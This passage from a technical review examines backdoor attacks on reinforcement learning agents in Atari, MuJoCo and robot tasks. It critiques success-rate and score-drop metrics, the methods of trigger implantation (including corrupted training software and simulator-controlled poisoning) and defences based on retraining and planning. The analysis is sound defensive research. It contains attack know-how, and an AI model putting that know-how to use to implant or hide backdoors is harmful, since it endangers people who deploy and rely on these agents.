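The contrast between ASR and score drop doesn't depend on that column. TrojanentRL had an even lower ASR on Space Invaders, 23.5%, and a larger score drop, 77.9%. InfrectroRL had an ASR of 100% in the same game, and its score drop was 4.5 points smaller than TrojanentRL's, though the table gives no standard deviations, so this difference may not mean much. On Q\*bert, Vyas and colleagues measured an ASR of 49.8% for BadRL, half of what Cui and colleagues had found, but the score drops in the two papers differ by less than two points.

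### A few mistakes can cost more than constant obedience

An invented game shows how a low ASR can ruin an episode. Suppose an episode has 20 dangerous moments, the agent earns a point for each one it survives, and the target action is fatal at every one of them. An unpoisoned agent scores 20. If the triggered agent takes the target action with probability $p$ each time, and otherwise plays correctly, its expected score is

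$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 25\%$, the agent would score about 3 points, a drop of 85%. Even at $p = 5\%$, it would lose 39% of its score. Early mistakes remove every later chance to score, so the loss grows much faster than the share of wrong actions.

A low ASR with a large score drop could also mean that the attack only partly worked. Space Invaders has six actions, so an agent choosing at random would take the target action about 17% of the time and play very badly. TrojanentRL's 23.5% isn't far above that. The trigger may have confused the agent into making harmful moves, most of which weren't the action the attacker chose. Vyas and colleagues don't report how often the agent took each of the other actions or how often an unpoisoned agent takes the target action, so their table can't show which explanation is right.

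At the other extreme, an agent that always obeys a permanent trigger repeats a single action. Its score drop is then

$$1 - \frac{J(\text{always } a^+)}{J(\pi^+)}$$

which depends on the game, the target action and the agent's clean score. Once the ASR is 100%, making the backdoor more reliable cannot increase the damage. All four attacks reached 100% on Beam Rider, yet their score drops range from 75.6% to 93.5%. That range probably reflects differences in the victims, the target actions or the timing of the trigger.

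Differences in clean scores alone could produce such a gap. InfrectroRL edited PPO agents trained for 10 million steps, while TrojanentRL trained actor-critic agents for 80 million. As a hypothetical example, if repeating the target action earned two agents 240 points each, an agent with a clean score of 1,000 would lose 76% and one with a clean score of 3,000 would lose 92%. The second loss is a larger percentage only because that agent's clean score was higher.

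The choice of target action may matter less than expected. Vyas and colleagues varied it for InfrectroRL in four games and found similar average scores. They suggest that repeating almost any action drives the agent into a corner or leaves it in the same place. But after a brief trigger, the agent can recover unless the chosen action does immediate harm. Evaluations therefore need to report both success rate and lost score. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports both for an attack through third-party policies, with a peak ASR above 90% and a loss of 80% of the victim's return.

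### Pong and scores below zero

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the game ends when either side reaches 21. Dividing by the clean score gives a drop of 200% for an agent that falls from 20 to −20. An agent that falls from 2 to −2 also has a drop of 200%, although it has merely gone from narrowly winning to narrowly losing. A better denominator is the distance from the clean score to the worst possible score:

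$$\frac{J(\pi^+) - J_\delta(\pi^+)}{J(\pi^+) - J_{\min}}$$

With $J_{\min} = -21$, the first agent's drop is 40/41, or 98%, and the second agent's is 4/23, or 17%. In games where the lowest score is zero, such as Breakout, this formula gives the same result as dividing by the clean score. It cannot be used for a task with no known worst score. A random policy's score can then replace $J_{\min}$, though an agent that does worse than random would still show a drop of more than 100%.

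Neither Cui and colleagues nor Vyas and colleagues give their formula for Pong. No score drop in either paper exceeds 100%, so they can't have simply divided by the clean score. For InfrectroRL, Vyas and colleagues also report raw Pong scores from tests of defences, which average −20.4 and −19.9. Agents that one of the defences had successfully repaired scored 20.9. If InfrectroRL's agent started from that level, dividing by the distance from 20.9 to −21 would give drops of 98.6% and 97.4%, but the comparison table lists 100.00%. Dividing by the clean score and capping the result at 100% would explain the difference, although the defences may instead have raised the triggered scores slightly.

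The choice affects how one reads TrojDRL's 87.8% on Pong. If the clean score is 20, an 87.8% drop relative to that score would leave the agent at about 2, still winning. Relative to the distance from −21, the same percentage would leave it at about −16, losing heavily. The direction of the measure can also cause confusion. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) labels a lower AER as better in comparison tables, while the joint paper treats a higher AER as a stronger attack. Publishing the raw scores with and without the trigger would settle both questions.

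### The cost of an attack that poisons no data

The poisoning rate is undefined for InfrectroRL because the attacker runs no training, so the numbers of triggered steps and total steps are both zero. Dividing by the number of steps in the victim's original training would give a rate of 0%, which would make the attack look effortless.

The attack's cost has to be stated as access and computing time instead. The attacker needs a copy of the trained network and a way to get the altered version to the victim, for example by uploading it to a public model repository under a similar name. The attack needs no training, validation or test data. Even if the clean return is high, a victim could detect the change by comparing the file with a trusted original, without playing any episodes.

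| Attack | Where the attacker intervenes | Poisoned share of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | The victim's training | 0.025% in the original targeted attack |
| BadRL | The victim's training, after work on a simulator | 0.002% to 0.003% |
| TrojanentRL | A software component used in training | 0.020% to 0.025% |
| InfrectroRL | The finished network, before deployment | Not applicable |

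TrojDRL and TrojanentRL have almost the same poisoning rate. TrojDRL's attacker needs access to the training run, while TrojanentRL's attacker needs to corrupt a component that the victim will install. BadRL has the lowest rate of the three training attacks, but its attacker must first estimate the value of every action.

Vyas and colleagues put InfrectroRL's computing time at minutes on a graphics processor, compared with hours or days for existing attacks. That comparison depends on whose computing time is counted. When an attacker poisons a training run that the victim would have carried out anyway, the victim does most of the computing and the attacker adds only the extra work. InfrectroRL likewise starts from a network that someone else has trained for 10 million steps.

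Vyas and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much clean return the edit can cost. It has the form

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\eta$ limits how much the edit changes which states follow one another, $B$ depends on the size of the affected weights, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the agent's actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 100 in discounted return. The first term alone exceeds 100 once $\eta$ is above about 0.5%, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes. The proof also assumes a simple network with continuous actions, while the Atari agents choose from a list, and Vyas and colleagues leave the extension to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, to future work. The measured clean-return ratios,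 between 85.2% and 100%, are therefore the better evidence of what the edit costs the victim in ordinary play.

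## Continuous control in MuJoCo, from lost matches to near-target actions

MuJoCo actions are continuous, so an agent almost never outputs exactly the target action. An attack success rate (ASR) that required the exact action could be 0% even for a backdoor that always brought the agent's action very close to the target. *BACKDOORL* (2021) avoided this problem by counting the matches the agent lost instead of its actions. Later papers count any action within a set distance of the target as a success.

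### Lost matches as the measure of success

In BACKDOORL, the victim plays against an opponent, and the trigger is something the opponent does. In the main tests, the opponent stood still for a short time. The simulated bodies are four-legged "ants" with 8 joints and humanoids with 17. In Run to Goal, two agents face each other and each tries to reach its finish line first. BACKDOORL tests this game once with ants and once with humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing when the opponent falls.

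The researchers trained one policy to win and another to lose quickly. They then trained the victim, a network with memory, to imitate the winning policy until the trigger appeared and the losing policy from then on. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, call this a policy-level backdoor because the attacker wants a particular result, whichever actions produce it.

The table gives the victim's wins, ties and losses as percentages of 1,000 games.

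| Game | Without trigger | With trigger | Fall in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9, 5.1, 45.0 | 23.8, 2.4, 73.8 | 26.1 points |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1, 0.7, 52.2 | 9.9, 69.3, 20.8 | 37.2 points |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9, 0, 50.1 | 17.0, 0, 83.0 | 32.9 points |
| Sumo | 28.1, 42.2, 29.7 | 10.9, 54.7, 34.4 | 17.2 points |

The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 points, far more than the roughly 2 points of sampling error. But the largest fall, in Run to Goal with humanoids, came entirely from an increase in ties. The trigger also reduced the victim's losing rate from 52.2% to 20.8%, so an attacker who wanted to win would have done better without it. The researchers write that the losing rate rises by 4 to 33 points, which isn't true of this game.

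If a tie counts as half a win, the victim's score in that game falls by only 2.9 points instead of 37.2, and in Sumo by 11.0 instead of 17.2. The other two results hardly change. Win rate is the right measure for an attacker who only wants to stop the victim from winning, but someone betting on the opponent would care about losses.

The experiment also lacks the control that Kiourti and colleagues had asked for, in which a normal victim faces the trigger. The baseline matches are between two normal agents, and neither stops moving on purpose. Standing still could handicap the opponent and make the backdoor look weaker than it is, or it could confuse a normal victim that has never met such an opponent and make the backdoor look stronger.

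Without the trigger, the backdoored agents won about as often as normal agents in three games. In Sumo, however, they won 28.1% of matches, compared with 35.5% for normal agents, and tied more often. The difference in win rate is more than three standard errors. If wins are counted as the return, the clean-return ratio is about 79%.

For Run to Goal with ants, the researchers also varied the poisoning rate. The triggered victim won 44.2% of games at a rate of 10%, 40.7% at 20%, 32.6% at 30% and 26.0% at 40%. They conclude that more poisoning makes the attack more harmful and less stealthy, but they measured only the harm, since they give no untriggered win rates for these four settings. The poisoning rate is probably the share of games with the trigger among those the victim imitates. If so, it isn't comparable with the share of poisoned steps in the Atari experiments.

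A longer trigger involves a similar trade-off. In the same game, the victim won 40.9% of matches when the opponent stood still for 5 steps and 5.0% when it stood still for 100, but the longer pause is easier to notice.

### How close is close enough

A match result doesn't show whether an attacker can make the agent do one particular thing. To measure that with continuous actions, Ma and colleagues set a tolerance. An action $a$ counts as a success if its straight-line distance from the target is at most 0.05:

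$$\lVert a - a^+ \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - a^+_j)^2} \le 0.05$$

The tolerance of 0.2 that Rathbun and colleagues used in 2026 applies instead to the component that misses by the most:

$$\lVert a - a^+ \rVert_\infty = \max_j |a_j - a^+_j| \le 0.2$$

Under this rule, an action with five of six joints on target still counts as a failure. *Fox in the Henhouse* applies the same kind of rule, with a tolerance of 0.01, in a game called Simple Push.

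How strict these rules are depends on the number of components. Suppose an agent picks each force independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and the target is −1 for every component. With a tolerance of 0.2, each component must fall between −1 and −0.8, a tenth of its range, so the chance of success with $n$ components is $0.1^n$. For the straight-line rule, the chance is the fraction of the whole range's volume that lies inside a small ball around the target.

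| Task | Components | Every component within 0.2 | Straight-line distance within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 51 billion |

On Half Cheetah, the success zone in the 2026 paper is about 50,000 times as large as the one Ma and colleagues used.

These odds also help explain why attacks that only adjust rewards work poorly here. An agent that never tries the target action cannot learn that it earns a high reward. Ma and colleagues therefore sometimes replaced the recorded action with one near the target. Without this step, their attack's average ASR on Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah in PyBullet, another physics simulator, fell from 88.8% to 42.1%.

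### Daze against PPO

In Daze, the 2026 paper's attack, the attacker controls the simulator but can neither see nor change rewards. If the agent misses the target action in a triggered state, the simulator replaces its actions for a while with random ones, which usually earn less reward.

Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets they had adapted to continuous actions by tying the poisoned reward to the action's distance from the target action. The victim agents learned with PPO, the poisoning rate was 1%, and the target action was −1 in every component. Each cell gives the mean over five seeds and 100 episodes, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

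| | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ASR** | | | |
| Daze | 92.4% ± 1.1 | 94.1% ± 2.1 | 98.5% ± 0.1 |
| Adapted TrojDRL | 20.3% ± 2.1 | 25.6% ± 3.9 | 65.5% ± 1.3 |
| Adapted SleeperNets | 3.3% ± 1.9 | 7.5% ± 3.2 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| **Clean return** | | | |
| Daze | 1,628 ± 100 | 2,322 ± 345 | −5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Adapted TrojDRL | 604 ± 322 | 985 ± 99 | −15.8 ± 1.5 |
| Adapted SleeperNets | 1,511 ± 92 | 1,932 ± 535 | −5.3 ± 0.5 |
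| No poisoning | 1,736 ± 95 | 2,085 ± 287 | −5.4 ± 1.5 |

Daze's lead in ASR is far too large to be noise, but its effect on clean return is harder to judge. On Half Cheetah, its clean return is 6% below that of unpoisoned agents, a gap of a little under two standard errors. On Hopper it is 11% higher, which is also within the noise. A second Hopper experiment at the same nominal settings, run as part of a test of different settings, gave an ASR of 92.4% and a clean return of 1,926. The two clean returns on Hopper differ by about 400 points, so five seeds can't establish whether Daze lowers the victim's clean return by a few percent on this task.

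The table has no ASR for unpoisoned agents, but the adapted SleeperNets agents are a rough substitute. They kept at least 87% of the clean return on Half Cheetah and Hopper and all of it on Reacher, and they rarely hit the target. An unpoisoned agent probably hits it rarely too, in which case nearly all of Daze's success comes from the backdoor. Still, the SleeperNets agents' 3.3% ASR on Half Cheetah is about 33,000 times the rate for uniform random actions. A weak backdoor could explain some of that, as could ordinary running, which may push several joints to their limits at once. The rate for uniform random actions is therefore a poor estimate of how often an unpoisoned agent hits the target.

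The adapted TrojDRL's 65.5% on Reacher is more doubtful. Its agents performed very badly even without the trigger, and such agents may well push both joints towards −1 most of the time. Counting near-target actions in clean states would show whether they do.

TrojDRL's weak results may also depend on how it was adapted. Ma and colleagues' own version gave a reward of 1 for any action within the tolerance and −1 for any other. On the PyBullet versions of these tasks, it had an ASR of 99.5% on Hopper and Reacher and 95.2% on Half Cheetah, even though their success zone is much smaller. But it kept only 44% of the normalised clean return on Hopper and 66% on Half Cheetah. Both teams found that TrojDRL damages clean performance on these two tasks, but they disagree about whether it implants the backdoor.

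### One agent, three success rates

A hypothetical agent with three joints shows how much ASR depends on the tolerance. In triggered states, the backdoor makes the agent draw each joint's action from a normal distribution with mean −0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. The target is −1 for every joint, and the simulator clips any force below −1 to −1. The same agent has an ASR of 13% at a tolerance of 0.1, 60% at 0.2 and 93% at 0.3.

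Requiring every joint to succeed also makes partial control look like failure. If the joints hit or miss independently, an ASR of 3.3% on Half Cheetah's six joints means that each joint is on target 57% of the time, while Daze's ASR of 92.4% means that each is on target 98.7% of the time. Joints controlled by one network won't really be independent, but a low ASR doesn't rule out a strong influence on the agent's movements. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) report an example in *TrojanTO*. After further clean training, their attack's success rate was close to zero, but the agent's actions in triggered states were still near the target.

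However, a larger tolerance doesn't always raise the measured success rate. Ma and colleagues used the same tolerance to decide which actions to reward during training, and widening it slightly brought no steady improvement. They suggest that a wider tolerance makes the link between the trigger and the target less clear.

A curve showing the share of actions within each distance of the target would avoid the choice of a single cut-off. Rathbun and colleagues define the attacker's aim as a small average distance, but their results table gives only the share within 0.2. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in learned simulators that a controller uses for planning or practice. It reports the cosine between the action and the target, along with the number of components that reach the target, and shows the trigger to clean models as a control. The cosine ignores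 size, so forces of −0.1 at every joint have a cosine of 1 with a target of −1 at every joint, though they are far too weak to count under the 0.2 rule.

### Targets in the corner of the range

A target action of −1 in every dimension lies in a corner of the action range, and clipping can make a corner much easier to hit. PPO samples actions from bell curves that extend beyond the range, and common PPO software clips any value outside it to the nearest limit. A backdoored agent can therefore center its bell curves well below −1, so that most samples are clipped to exactly −1.

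With three joints and a standard deviation of 0.5, an agent that centres its action distributions at −2 gets about 98% of its clipped actions within 0.2 of a target of −1 on every joint. If the target is 0 on every joint, the agent does best by centring the distributions at 0, but then only 3% of its actions succeed. Clipping also produces exact matches at a corner of the action space, which almost never happen elsewhere.

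The 2026 paper's formula for ASR does not specify whether $a$ is the action before or after clipping. If it is the action before clipping, −2 would count as a miss, and an ASR of 94.1% on Hopper would require a standard deviation of no more than about 0.09 at each joint. That is small for an agent that explores by randomly varying its actions, so the reported ASR is probably based on clipped actions or on the means of the action distributions.

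Dai and colleagues directly tested the choice of target action. They triggered the backdoor at one step per episode and counted the episodes in which every component of the action fell within the tolerance of the target. Their victims are sequence models that learn from recorded play, so the results may not carry over to PPO.

| Target | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |
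| 1 everywhere | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 0 everywhere | 51.3% | 77.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 and −0.5 in turn | 43.5% | 16.0% | 25.3% |

Uniform random actions would reverse this order, since a target of 0 has room for error on both sides. At a tolerance of 0.2 on Hopper, they would hit 0 at every joint 0.8% of the time and −1 at every joint 0.1% of the time. Corners are therefore easier for a trained network to hit, despite being harder to hit by chance. All of Daze's continuous targets were corners, as were those of Ma and colleagues on PyBullet, so their success rates are little guide to how well an attacker could force, for instance, half power at one joint and none at another.

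Success at a single step is also a poor measure of damage. In another test, Dai and colleagues kept the trigger on for five steps in a row, and the agent earned 77% of the normal return, compared with 87% without the trigger. With ten steps, it earned 2%. The Daze results for MuJoCo don't include the return under the trigger.

### Disturbed steps beyond the poisoning rate

The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, and Daze's random actions disturbed another 2.0% on Half Cheetah, 0.3% on Hopper and 0.19% on Reacher. Over 2 million training steps, Half Cheetah therefore had about 20,000 triggered steps and another 40,000 disturbed ones. The total was 3% on Half Cheetah, three times the stated rate, and 1.3% on Hopper.

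The number of disturbed steps depends on how quickly the agent learns the target action, since an agent that takes it isn't disturbed. Half Cheetah agents must match six action components, and they averaged two disturbed steps per trigger, compared with 0.3 on Hopper. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that Daze altered more steps than the other attacks. They say that higher poisoning rates didn't help those attacks and often lowered their clean returns, but they give no figures for those runs.

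Daze also reached 95.2% on Hopper at a lower poisoning rate, with only 0.25% of steps triggered, when the penalty lasted twice as long. The paper doesn't report the disturbed steps for that setting, so it's unclear whether the attack altered less of the training overall.

Daze leaves a trace even when the agent responds to the trigger as intended, because the simulator then returns the same state without the trigger and doesn't advance the physics. A victim who compared successive states would see a moving body freeze for one step. Rathbun and colleagues expect that an attacker could hide the triggers and random actions among the random variations that many simulators add on purpose, but they didn't test this.

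The trigger in the MuJoCo tests was an artificial extra input, so the tests can't show whether a victim would notice a realistic trigger. The extra input may also have made the backdoor easier to learn. When Dai and colleagues wrote their trigger into three of Half Cheetah's existing inputs instead, the ASR ranged from 0% to 91.5% depending on which three they chose.

### What the robot trials measured

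Rathbun and colleagues also trained agents for two robots with depth cameras. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot has to wait for another robot before crossing. In Waiter, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the camera. For the physical trials, the researchers cut it out of foam.

The results table labels these tasks "real world", but its figures come from simulation. Daze had an ASR of 92.3% on Intersection and 93.2% on Waiter, with standard deviations of just over 6 points. Its clean return was 227 ± 14 on Intersection, compared with 238 ± 2 for unpoisoned agents, and 393 ± 89 on Waiter, compared with 441 ± 19. The adapted SleeperNets had a higher ASR on Intersection (99.8%), but its clean return there was 159 ± 138. On Waiter, its ASR was 74.5%, with a standard deviation of 49.4 points. Five success rates between 0% and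 100% with a mean of 74.5% can't have a standard deviation that large, so the figure may come from fewer runs, some of which failed completely.

For the physical robots, the researchers provide videos and charts of the speeds they recorded in two runs of each task, with and without the trigger. They give no success rate, so the trials show that the backdoor can work on real hardware but not how often it does. On Intersection, the triggered robot drove forward, hardly turned and hit the other robot. On Waiter, the target was to accelerate while turning left. The robot always accelerated forward even without the trigger, so only its turning can count as evidence of the backdoor. With the trigger, the turning changed from a mixture of directions to almost entirely left.

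*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports success rates for a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 trained with PPO to reach a goal without hitting anything. With 5% of training steps poisoned, the paper's own attack produced the target behaviour in 83.5% of trials with a printed floor patch, compared with 34.5% for TrojDRL, 57.0% for BadRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets. Without the patch, the four backdoored robots reached the goal in 85.6% to 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned one. The attack success rates count whole manoeuvres, such as a right turn or a full stop, so an attack could succeed without the robot ever coming within 0.2 of a particular motor command.

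## Whether a backdoor survives further clean training

A victim who obtains a trained agent may train it further, either to adapt it to a new setting or to remove any backdoor. A high ASR at delivery is of little use to the attacker if some clean training then erases the backdoor. Most attack papers don't test whether the backdoor survives, but the few that do generally find that clean training weakens it slowly and leaves part of it in place.

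### Why clean training barely reaches the backdoor

During clean training the agent never meets a triggered state, so it never loses reward for taking the target action there. Its response to the trigger can change only as a side effect of learning about clean states, because the same network handles both. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the target action in state $x$. Suppose the learner makes a small correction $g$ to this score in a clean state $s$, with step size $\eta$. The score in a triggered state $\delta(s')$ then changes by approximately

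$$\Delta f_\theta(\delta(s')) \approx \eta\, g\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\delta(s')) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)$$

The dot product measures how much the two scores depend on the same weights. If it is close to zero, the backdoor hardly changes, however much the agent learns about clean states. If it is large, the backdoor may weaken or strengthen, depending on the sign of the correction. The corrections also tend to be small, because a backdoored agent with a full clean return has little left to learn.

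In MuJoCo, the trigger was an extra input. If that input is 0 whenever the trigger is absent, clean training cannot change the weights attached to it, only the weights in later layers that carry its signal to the output. Atari networks usually process the screen with convolutional filters, which apply the same weights at every position, so clean training also changes the weights that detect a trigger patch in the corner.

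Triggers that consist of an opponent's behaviour may fade faster, because normal opponents can produce them by accident. If a normal opponent stands still for a moment, an agent whose trigger is that pause will misbehave and lose reward, and ordinary training will correct the misbehaviour.

With DQN, the learner may go on training on poisoned data after the attacker has stopped. If the replay memory holds $N$ records and a share $\beta$ of them carry the trigger, the share after $n$ further clean steps is

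$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \quad \text{for } n \le N$$

With a memory of one million records and $\beta = 0.025\%$, 250 poisoned records remain when clean training begins. At 32 draws per step, the learner uses each of them about 16 more times on average before overwriting it. PPO discards its last poisoned batch after a few passes, and A2C after one update. A DQN victim can avoid reusing poisoned records by keeping only the network and starting with an empty memory. None of the retraining tests below isolates the effect of these leftover records.

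### The same 20,000 states, bunched or spread out

The failed Breakout runs by Kiourti and colleagues, in which all 20,000 poisoned states came together, seem to bear on forgetting.

| Placement of the poisoned states | Clean states afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | Almost 80 million | Failed |
| All in the middle | About 40 million | Failed |
| All at the end | None | Failed |
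| Evenly spaced | At most about 4,000 | Worked |

The simplest explanation for all three failures is that the agent never learned the backdoor. The first two would also fit an agent that learned the backdoor and then forgot it, but the third run ended before the agent had time to forget anything. Kiourti and colleagues describe bunched poisoning as a failure to install the backdoor.

The number of network updates that included poisoned states may explain this result. Each update uses 160 states, so 20,000 consecutive poisoned states fill only 125 updates, while 20,000 evenly spaced ones reach 20,000 updates. Because 32 games run in parallel, the consecutive states also cover only 625 states per game, or about 42 seconds of play. The total number of poisoned states was probably not the obstacle, since BadRL's training curve on the same game reached an ASR of 100% after perhaps only about 144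 poisoned states spread over many updates, although BadRL also tuned its trigger.

However, the run with late poisoning may not have been a fair test of learning. Vyas and colleagues used the same type of learner for TrojanentRL and lowered its learning rate gradually over all 80 million steps. If the TrojDRL runs did the same, and the rate fell linearly to zero, it averaged about 0.01% of its initial value over the last 20,000 states, so training on them could hardly have changed the network. The late failure would then be little evidence about the other two runs, and the agent could still have learned the backdoor early and lost it.

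Poisoning a trained agent can work when the attacker has more time. Ma and colleagues implanted backdoors in agents that had already learned six simple control tasks and reached an average ASR of 74.5%, about 10 points lower than when they poisoned training from the start. They attribute the difference to a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn new things as training goes on. The complete failure in Breakout therefore probably had more to do with the small number of updates, and perhaps the low learning rate, than with the late start.

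Measuring the ASR immediately after each block of poisoned states would show whether the agent forgot the backdoor or never learned it. A high value followed by a decline would mean forgetting, and a value near the base rate would mean the agent hadn't learned it. Kiourti and colleagues plot scores during training but don't report the ASR at these points.

### Retraining on clean games, and on triggered ones

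*BACKDOORL* tested retraining by generating 1,000 normal episodes for each of its four games and training the victim on them for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. It then ran 1,000 games with the trigger.

| Game | Triggered win rate before | After | Share of the lost wins recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 5.0% | None |
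| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

The last column divides the rise in win rate by the fall that the trigger had caused. The researchers don't report whether retraining changed how often the victim wins without the trigger, so the column is based on the assumption that it didn't. They suspect that the humanoid in Run to Goal overfitted to the 1,000 episodes. This result is also hard to interpret because 69% of the triggered games were ties before retraining, and the researchers don't report the tie rate afterwards.

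Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by at most about 1 point. The researchers conclude that retraining strengthens the winning behaviour but can't make the victim forget the losing one, because normal games rarely contain the trigger. This fits the mechanism above. But if the extra epochs reused the same 1,000 episodes, as the description suggests, the plateau shows only that the victim had learned all it could from them. More varied clean games might have helped further.

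*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) retrains the agent on triggered states. The defender first trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's. This opponent acts for 10 to 40 steps and then stands still for 50 more, while the defender checks whether the suspect agent falls over or its reward collapses. Any sequence of the opponent's actions that causes either failure counts as a pseudo-trigger, even if it differs from the attacker's trigger. The defender then replaces the agent's bad moves in those games with good ones and trains the agent to imitate the corrected games, mixed with clean ones.

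With equal amounts of data, this method's win rates were at least 3 points higher than those of BACKDOORL's plain retraining in all four games. This supports the idea that clean training is slow because it lacks triggered examples. In a separate test of how many pseudo-triggers the method needs, Guo and colleagues used 10,000 clean games for the ants and 100,000 for each humanoid task, which is 10 to 100 times as many as in the BACKDOORL test. About 1,500 pseudo-triggers were enough for the humanoids, but for the ants, using more than 1,000 made the repaired agent worse.

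The amount of data may also explain why PolicyCleanse did less well when another paper, *Plan2Cleanse*, tested it. In Run to Goal, it raised a humanoid's win rate with the trigger present only from 34.7% to 39.7%, compared with 47.0% for a normal agent. *Plan2Cleanse* used 50,000 state-action pairs for the retraining, which is fewer than 800 games at around 65 steps per game, a typical length in the BACKDOORL experiments.

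### Atari agents after SHINE and BIRD

SHINE and BIRD are defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the network. SHINE retrains the agent to ignore the reconstructed patch. BIRD also targets the neurons that respond most strongly to the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues applied both to agents that TrojDRL had poisoned and reported these average scores with the trigger present:

| Game | After SHINE | After BIRD |
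|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Breakout | 330 | 275 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 548 |

In Pong, where the maximum is 21, the repaired agents played almost perfectly. In Space Invaders, they scored about 91% of the 600 points that Vyas and colleagues give as normal for a PPO agent. The Breakout score of 330 is harder to interpret, because the published clean scores for TrojDRL's learner are between 470 and 565. Some of the backdoor may have remained, or retraining may have made the agent worse at the game. The table has no scores from before the defence or without the trigger, either of which would help to show which happened.

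TrojDRL's backdoor may also have been weak in two of the three games before the defences were applied. In the same paper's comparison of attacks, its ASR was only about 27% on Breakout and Space Invaders, though those may not have been the same agents. Some other backdoors survived both defences.

Vyas and colleagues don't state how much data the retraining used. *Plan2Cleanse* ran BIRD with about 30,000 clean steps in Pong and 50,000 in Breakout, far fewer than the 80 million in a TrojDRL run. It classifies SHINE as needing no clean data but couldn't reproduce SHINE's published results, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author. The good scores after SHINE therefore need confirmation from another team.

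### Planning around a backdoor that stays in the network

*Plan2Cleanse* describes a defence that requires no retraining. Before deployment, the defender uses a simulator to search for inputs that make the agent fail. During play, a planner checks for those inputs. When one appears, the planner simulates several actions and replaces the agent's choice with the one that has the highest estimated return. For a humanoid, each replacement takes about 2,000 simulated steps.

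The table compares this approach with others on two Atari games. Neural Cleanse and BIRD retrain the network. Provable Defense filters each screen before the agent sees it, based on 12,000 steps of clean play.

| Defence | Pong, with trigger | Pong, without | Breakout, with trigger | Breakout, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
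| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Provable Defense | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

Retraining lowered clean return. BIRD's Breakout agent lost 13% of its clean score, and Neural Cleanse's agent lost 64%. The planner left clean play unchanged because it intervened only when it detected a trigger. For both BIRD and Provable Defense, the scores and standard deviations are identical with and without the trigger. Separate tests would be very unlikely to match this exactly, so the researchers may have entered one measurement twice.

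On the humanoid version of Run to Goal, planning raised the triggered win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the normal agent's 47.0%. Removing the effect of a backdoor can't by itself make an agent better than normal, so some of the gain must come from chance or from planning improving the agent's play in general. A normal agent with the same planner would have been the right comparison. On the ant version, the triggered win rate with planning was only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

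These results don't measure persistence, because the network's weights never change. If the victim switches the planner off or the planner misses a trigger, the backdoor works as before. Any comparison of defences therefore needs to list planning and retraining separately, even when they produce the same triggered score.

### When the training software implants the backdoor again

TrojanentRL can survive retraining from scratch, because the corrupted software component implants the backdoor in every new network trained with it. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack withstands every defence based on retraining, as long as the defender uses the same code. They argue this from the attack's design and did not test TrojanentRL against SHINE or BIRD.

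The argument is convincing for a full new training run, but less so for a short one. The corrupted component poisons 0.020% to 0.025% of steps, so a defender who retrains for 50,000 steps would add at most about 13 poisoned steps. These might not be enough to maintain the backdoor against a defence that trains the agent to ignore the trigger.

To locate a backdoor, a defender can train a new network from scratch with the suspect software and separately retrain the old network with trusted software. If the new network responds to the trigger, the suspect software is implanting the backdoor. If the old network still responds after retraining, the backdoor has survived in its weights. A single test that combines the old network with the suspect software can't distinguish these cases.

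### How quickly the success rate falls

Persistence, the ASR after clean training divided by the ASR before, depends on how long the clean training lasted. A more informative measure is the number of clean steps until the ASR has halved. With $b$ for the base rate and $\mathrm{ASR}(n)$ for the success rate after $n$ clean steps,

$$n_{1/2} = \min\Big\{\,n : \mathrm{ASR}(n) - b \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{ASR}(0) - b\big)\Big\}$$

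Measuring ASR only before and after clean training doesn't show whether the backdoor is still weakening. Suppose two agents both start at an ASR of 95% and are both at 76% after a million clean steps, so persistence is 80% for each. The first fell to 76% in the first 100,000 steps and has stayed there since. The second stayed at 95% for 900,000 steps and is now losing 19 points every 100,000 steps. With a base rate of 30%, the halfway point is 62.5%. The second agent will reach it in about 70,000 more steps if the fall continues at the same rate, while the first may never reach it.

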